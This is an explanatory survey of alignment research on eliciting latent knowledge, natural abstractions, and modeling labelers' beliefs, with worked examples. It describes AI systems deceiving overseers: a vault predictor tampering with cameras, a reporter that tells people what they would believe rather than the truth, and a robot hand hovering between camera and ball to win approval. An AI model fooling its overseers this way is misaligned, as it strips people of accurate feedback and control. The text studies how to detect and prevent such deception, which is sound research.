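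If the predictor correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, called the reporter, that uses these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. This is feature-level feedback because people label one feature of each case instead of judging the whole video.

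Two different reporters would fit these labels. The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's own model. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while a person only distinguishes "in the vault" from "in a robber's bag". The translator would look up where the diamond is and choose the matching description. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two reporters give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but the human simulator fits the labels better when labelers make mistakes.

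"A person would believe the diamond is there" is a spurious feature that stands in for "the diamond is there". Asking people about the diamond instead of the video doesn't remove the spurious feature, because the same people answer after watching the same video.

Christiano and colleagues then go through possible remedies and reject each one if they can think of a plausible case in which it fails. The table shows some of them:

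| Remedy | How training could still produce a human simulator |
|---|---|
| Someone operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and supplies the labels | The reporter simulates a more thorough observer, who still misses tricks based on physics that people don't know |
| AI assistants first help people learn more science | Training may give the predictor new knowledge much more cheaply than anyone could explain it to people |
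| A search finds the changes to people's own model of the world that help them predict best | The best model may contain nothing that people recognize as a diamond |
| Training favors simple reporters | If the predictor's model is big enough, translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Training favors fast reporters | Translation may also be slower, unless the training questions are hard enough to slow the simulator down |
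| Training penalizes inconsistent answers about similar cases | The reporter may learn to make its answers look consistent |

This method shows that a remedy can fail but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues chose it because they want training methods that keep working no matter how capable AI systems become. They regard their arguments against the last two remedies as inconclusive. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still treats it as an open problem to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from one that it will only appear to stay.

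### Values that refer to a model of the world

The vault's owner wants the diamond to be safe, not just to believe that it is. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that most human values are like this. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. People care about the actual state of these things, even when they will never check it, as with the happiness of someone they will never meet.

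These variables belong to a person's model of the world, which may be wrong. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants actual ghosts to be happy, but if ghosts don't exist, a machine that tries to help has nothing to make happy.

Outcome feedback can miss such values entirely. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows someone pictures from possible worlds, and the person ranks them. A genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but the person notices it only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system may infer that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. The person could rank the system's actions instead, but would then have to predict their effects. Some actions might even involve concepts the person lacks, as genetic engineering would have for someone in a premodern society.

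A machine that adopted the person's model would adopt the model's errors too and predict badly, as a learner in the maze would have. If the machine uses its own model, the variables the person cares about may have no counterpart in it. *The Pointers Problem* gives one reason for hope. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps predict what others will be like. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognize this pattern, because it is useful for prediction.

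### Whether different learners find the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this reasoning to many other concepts, predicting that different learners will arrive at them because the world contains the corresponding patterns. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to three kinds of evidence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a word might refer to. Neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret. Different networks also seem to develop similar internal representations, as Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024.

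Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because babies and adults have similar brains and most of the networks learned from material that people made. The human concepts found in AlphaZero are better evidence, because it trained without human games.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove when a concept is guaranteed to translate. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Anyone who knows either person's variable learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Bob's variable is then guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. They call a variable like Alice's a natural latent.

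For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two separate regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Either state determines the temperature almost exactly, and given the temperature, one state provides no further information about the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

The proof has two halves. First, suppose Bob's variable did not determine whether the temperature is 20 or 30 degrees. The two regions are independent given his variable, so one could sometimes indicate 20 degrees while the other indicates 30. But they always agree, so Bob's variable must determine the temperature. Second, Bob can use X₁ itself as his variable, since looking at X₁ again tells someone who already knows it nothing more about X₂. In that case, Alice's variable can follow from his only if X₁ determines it. The same argument applies to X₂.

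The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

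People can value things that aren't natural latents. Suppose someone cares about the total of two unrelated bills. Neither bill alone reveals the total, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that another mind's concepts determine it. A learner that sees both bills can add them up, but it may have no reason to until someone asks.

The theorem also requires the two minds to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. In the vault, the predictor can predict what the camera will show after complicated actions, and people can't. The predictor and people may agree about ordinary views of a diamond, but the theorem doesn't cover the cases of tampering where a translation matters most. It also puts no limit on how complicated the translation is, so training could still find a human simulator first, as Christiano and colleagues worry, even when a perfect translation exists.

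Christiano and colleagues are more doubtful that AI systems will share human concepts at all. An AI system might predict what happens in a society using principles about how ideas spread, without any reference to individual people. They worry most about "messy" differences, where part of a system's thinking doesn't use anything people would recognize as concepts. They point out that people can interpret some of what happens inside language models but much of the rest remains unexplained, and that this could get worse as models surpass human abilities. Hewitt and colleagues also expect this gap to widen.

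These positions are partly compatible. A learner could share the concepts "diamond" and "camera" with people and still rely on something people have no word for to fool the camera.

### A labeler who judges what they believe happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) treats the problem of fooled labelers mathematically. It starts from an experiment that OpenAI researchers described in 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Labelers watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only hovering between the camera and the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball. Lang and Forré propose treating the approval as a judgment of what the labeler believed had happened. If the labeler thought the hand was grasping the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good.

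In their model, the labeler's ontology assigns every possible course of events ξ a list of feature strengths, φ₁(ξ), φ₂(ξ) and so on. The value of ξ to the labeler is the usual weighted sum:

G(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

The labeler sees only an observation o, such as a video, and believes that the features are present to the degrees b₁(o), b₂(o) and so on. The feedback uses the same weights but the believed features:

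F(o) = θ₁b₁(o) + θ₂b₂(o) + …

Assume that the learner knows the ontology, the beliefs and the feedback, but not the weights. How much of G can it work out? Lang and Forré's answer follows in four steps:

1. Let θ be the true weights and θ′ any others that explain all the feedback. Write δ for the difference θ′ − θ.
2. Both sets of weights give the same F(o) for every observation. Subtracting one from the other gives δ₁b₁(o) + δ₂b₂(o) + … = 0 for every o, so the feedback can't detect the change δ.
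3. The two sets of weights assign values to ξ that differ by δ₁φ₁(ξ) + δ₂φ₂(ξ) + ….
4. Conversely, adding any undetectable δ to the true weights leaves all the feedback unchanged, so the learner can't rule out the result.

The undetermined part of the value function is therefore exactly what the ontology produces from undetectable changes in the weights. Lang and Forré call this the ambiguity. In linear algebra terms, it is the image, under the ontology, of the kernel of the belief function. If the learner already knows something about the weights, only changes consistent with that knowledge count.

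### Two features and two camera angles

Take two features, "ball grasped" and "hand in front of ball", where the second means that the hand blocks the view of the ball without holding it. Suppose a grasp is worth 5 points to the labeler, and blocking the view is worth −1, slightly worse than doing nothing. The labeler always believes the ball is grasped when looking from the front, but can see from the side whether it is.

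| What happens | True features | Believed from the front | Feedback | Believed from the side | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand grasps the ball | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 | (1, 0) | 5 |
| The hand is only in front | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 5 | (0, 1) | −1 |

A learner that ignores beliefs and sees only the front camera's feedback concludes that both events are worth 5 points, so the robot has no reason to grasp the ball. A learner that models the beliefs gets the same equation, 1·θ₁ + 0·θ₂ = 5, from every front-camera video. This fixes θ₁ at 5 but leaves θ₂ undetermined, however many videos the learner sees. The undetectable changes are those of the form (0, t). They don't affect the value of a grasp, but they change the value of blocking the view from −1 to −1 + t, which can be any number.

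One video from the side, in which the hand is only in front of the ball, adds the equation 0·θ₁ + 1·θ₂ = −1. An undetectable change to (θ₁, θ₂) must now be zero in both components, so the ambiguity disappears.

The correct θ₂ can still be recovered when the labeler sees imperfectly. Suppose a blurred side view leaves them half convinced of each feature, so that b = (0.5, 0.5) and the feedback is 2. Then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5·θ₂ = 2, so θ₂ is again −1. But the learner needs an accurate model of the labeler's uncertainty. If it uses b = (0.2, 0.8) instead, it gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.8·θ₂ = 2, so θ₂ = 1.25, and it rewards the hand for blocking the view. Lang and Forré prove their results for exact models of belief and leave approximate ones to later work.

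Comparisons between videos give less information than scores. From the side camera, they could show that a grasp is worth 6 points more than blocking the view, but weights of 7 and 1 fit that just as well as 5 and −1. Only the first pair makes blocking the view better than doing nothing. To find out whether it is better, the labeler has to compare a video in which the view is blocked with one in which the hand does nothing.

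Feedback determines the whole value function if the feature strengths of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of feature strengths that the labeler believed in for some observations. Lang and Forré call a model of the labeler's beliefs complete when it meets this condition. In one of their examples, a labeler reviews code and overlooks a security flaw. The learner can't tell whether such flaws are good or bad if the labeler never notices one in any code. Noticing one in another piece of code is enough to give the learner this information, and the first mistake then does no harm. A labeler can therefore misjudge many cases, as long as the learner knows about the mistakes and the labeler recognizes each kind of problem somewhere.

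Good features make this very efficient. Lang and Forré also imagine a child, Alice, who cares about four features of stories. She gives four stories scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4, and these are enough to find her weights:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Nonlinear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
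| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Alice's weights | −2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | |

If the learner already knows that scariness and moral lessons have opposite weights for every child, it doesn't need the third story.

### Translating features without knowing the labeler's list

In practice, nobody can write down a labeler's features and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker condition. The learner can use its own features if some linear formula turns them into the labeler's features and also turns the learner's description of the labeler's beliefs into the labeler's actual beliefs. Nobody needs to find this formula, as long as it exists.

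Suppose the learner has no concept of grasping. It measures whether the fingers hold the ball (h) and whether the hand covers the ball in the front camera's view (c). A grasping hand covers the ball too, so the labeler's features are

ball grasped = h, hand in front of ball = c − h

The labeler's value is 5h − (c − h) = 6h − c. A learner that doesn't know this formula can still find the weights 6 and −1. From the front, the labeler believes that the hand both holds and covers the ball and gives a value of 5, so the two weights must add up to 5. When a side view shows that the hand is only in front of the ball, the labeler believes that the hand covers the ball without holding it and gives a value of −1. The weight on c is therefore −1, and the weight on h is 6.

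A richer set of features can create new ambiguity. Lang and Forré show this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The labeler watches from below and sees whether the hand is to the left or right, but not which row it is in. Suppose the learner considers it possible that pressing in one arrangement is worth 1 point and pressing in its mirror image is worth −1. The labeler considers the two arrangements equally likely, so the points cancel and the feedback can't reveal them. The ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that mirror images have the same value. They do for the labeler in this example, but if a labeler did care about the difference, a learner that made this assumption would never discover its mistake.

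### Using foundation models for the ontology and the beliefs

Lang and Forré suggest that the learner's features could be the activations of a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). Their main reason is evidence that such models represent many human concepts as directions in their activations, which a linear formula can extract. They cite sparse autoencoders as an example. But Ghosh and colleagues found that the features a sparse autoencoder produces depend partly on the tool itself.

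One version of the foundation model would process everything that happened. Another would process what the labeler saw and would have to represent it as the labeler understood it. Researchers would train a weighted sum of the second version's activations to predict the feedback, then apply the same weights to the first version's activations to evaluate what really happened.

Everything depends on reproducing the labeler's understanding, and Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest several ways:

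- If the labeler's only problem is missing information, the same model can serve for both purposes, provided that it processes only what the labeler saw while it learns from the feedback. This should work for the hand and the ball if the front view really contains no sign of what the hand is doing.
- If the labeler also overlooks things that are visible, an instruction could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or further training could have the same effect.
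- An earlier version of the model, saved during its training, may have blind spots like the labeler's because it is less capable.

An instruction may change the model's answers without changing its activations. Lang and Forré cite studies in which researchers could read from a model's activations whether a statement was true even when the model's answer was false. But they also cite work in which a model trained to predict human behavior developed activations that helped predict people's brain activity. An earlier version of a model may be less capable than the final one but still miss different things than a person does. A person might miss a subtle error in code but easily see that a hand isn't touching a ball, while the earlier model could catch the error and miss the gap between the hand and the ball.

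Completeness is also much harder to achieve with so many features. Suppose the activations in one layer consist of 4,096 numbers, as in the language model that Zhang and colleagues used for their reward model, and vary in all possible directions. Then 4,095 judgments always leave some ambiguity about the weights. Training would choose one of the remaining sets of weights, perhaps a good one, but the theorem no longer guarantees that. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how well the proposal works.

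### Whether the labeler's features can express what they value

The theorem assumes that the labeler's value function is a weighted sum of the labeler's features. Lang and Forré point out that this is always trivially possible, because the list of features could contain only "goodness", with a weight of 1. But a learner could determine how much goodness each course of events contains only if it already had the labeler's value function. The assumption is therefore useful only if the features are easier to determine than the values, as "ball grasped" is.

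With ordinary features, a weighted sum may not be enough, as with the labeler who considers a drive only as good as its weaker feature. Designers can sometimes make a weighted sum work by adding combinations, such as "grasped and undamaged", as new features. But ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, so the learner would need feedback on far more cases. Lang and Forré mention value functions that aren't weighted sums as a subject for later work.

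A missing feature is harder to notice. Suppose the labeler would take off 3 points if the robot damaged the ball, but the model has only the two features from the example. If every grasp in the videos is gentle, the feedback is still 5 and −1, and the ambiguity is still zero by the theorem. The learner will then assign 5 points to a crushing grip when the labeler would give it 2. Zero ambiguity means only that a single value function fits the feedback and the assumed features. Videos of damaged balls would at least reveal a contradiction, as hard braking did in the driving example.

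Foundation models could help, since their activations probably contain information about damage even if no one thought to list it. The learner would still need feedback on some damaged balls to learn that the labeler objects to damage. And if the labeler can't see the damage in any video, even a perfect description of the ball won't reveal how much they mind it.

### When the labeler's concepts change

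Lang and Forré's labeler has a fixed set of features, but people sometimes learn that one of their concepts covers two different things. Suppose the labeler calls the ball "grasped" both when the fingers close around it and when it rests on them, and later learns to tell these apart. If all the earlier videos showed closed fingers, the value of a resting ball is undetermined again, because no feedback depended on it. If the videos showed both and each got 5 points, the learner could give both features a weight of 5. But the labeler might have given the resting ball less after noticing the difference, so the old scores don't determine what the new weights should be.

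The diamond machine has the same problem with carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. "Carbon" could mean any nucleus with six protons or only the ordinary kind. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have chosen between these meanings, so the machine could not learn such a choice from their feedback about diamonds, however much they gave.

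Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of someone people should care about a great deal. If people describe minds by their parts and abilities, chimpanzees have some of those that matter in humans, such as empathy and planning, but lack others, such as full language. People could agree on all the biological facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Redefining "person" in terms of these parts and abilities is therefore partly a decision about values, and translating between ontologies isn't enough to settle it.

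A machine could ask people about such cases, but it would first have to recognize that a case is doubtful. It would also need to identify whom to ask. Arbital warns that a machine that defines its programmers in terms of indivisible atoms might no longer be able to find them.

Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid many of these decisions by giving AI systems the more limited goal of keeping people safe, preserving their options, and letting them decide later what they want. They believe this would require answering only plain factual questions, such as whether someone is alive or whether a diamond is in a room. People could then change their concepts without having to correct everything a machine had learned from the old ones. The machine would still need a concept of "people" that stays correct as its model of the world changes.
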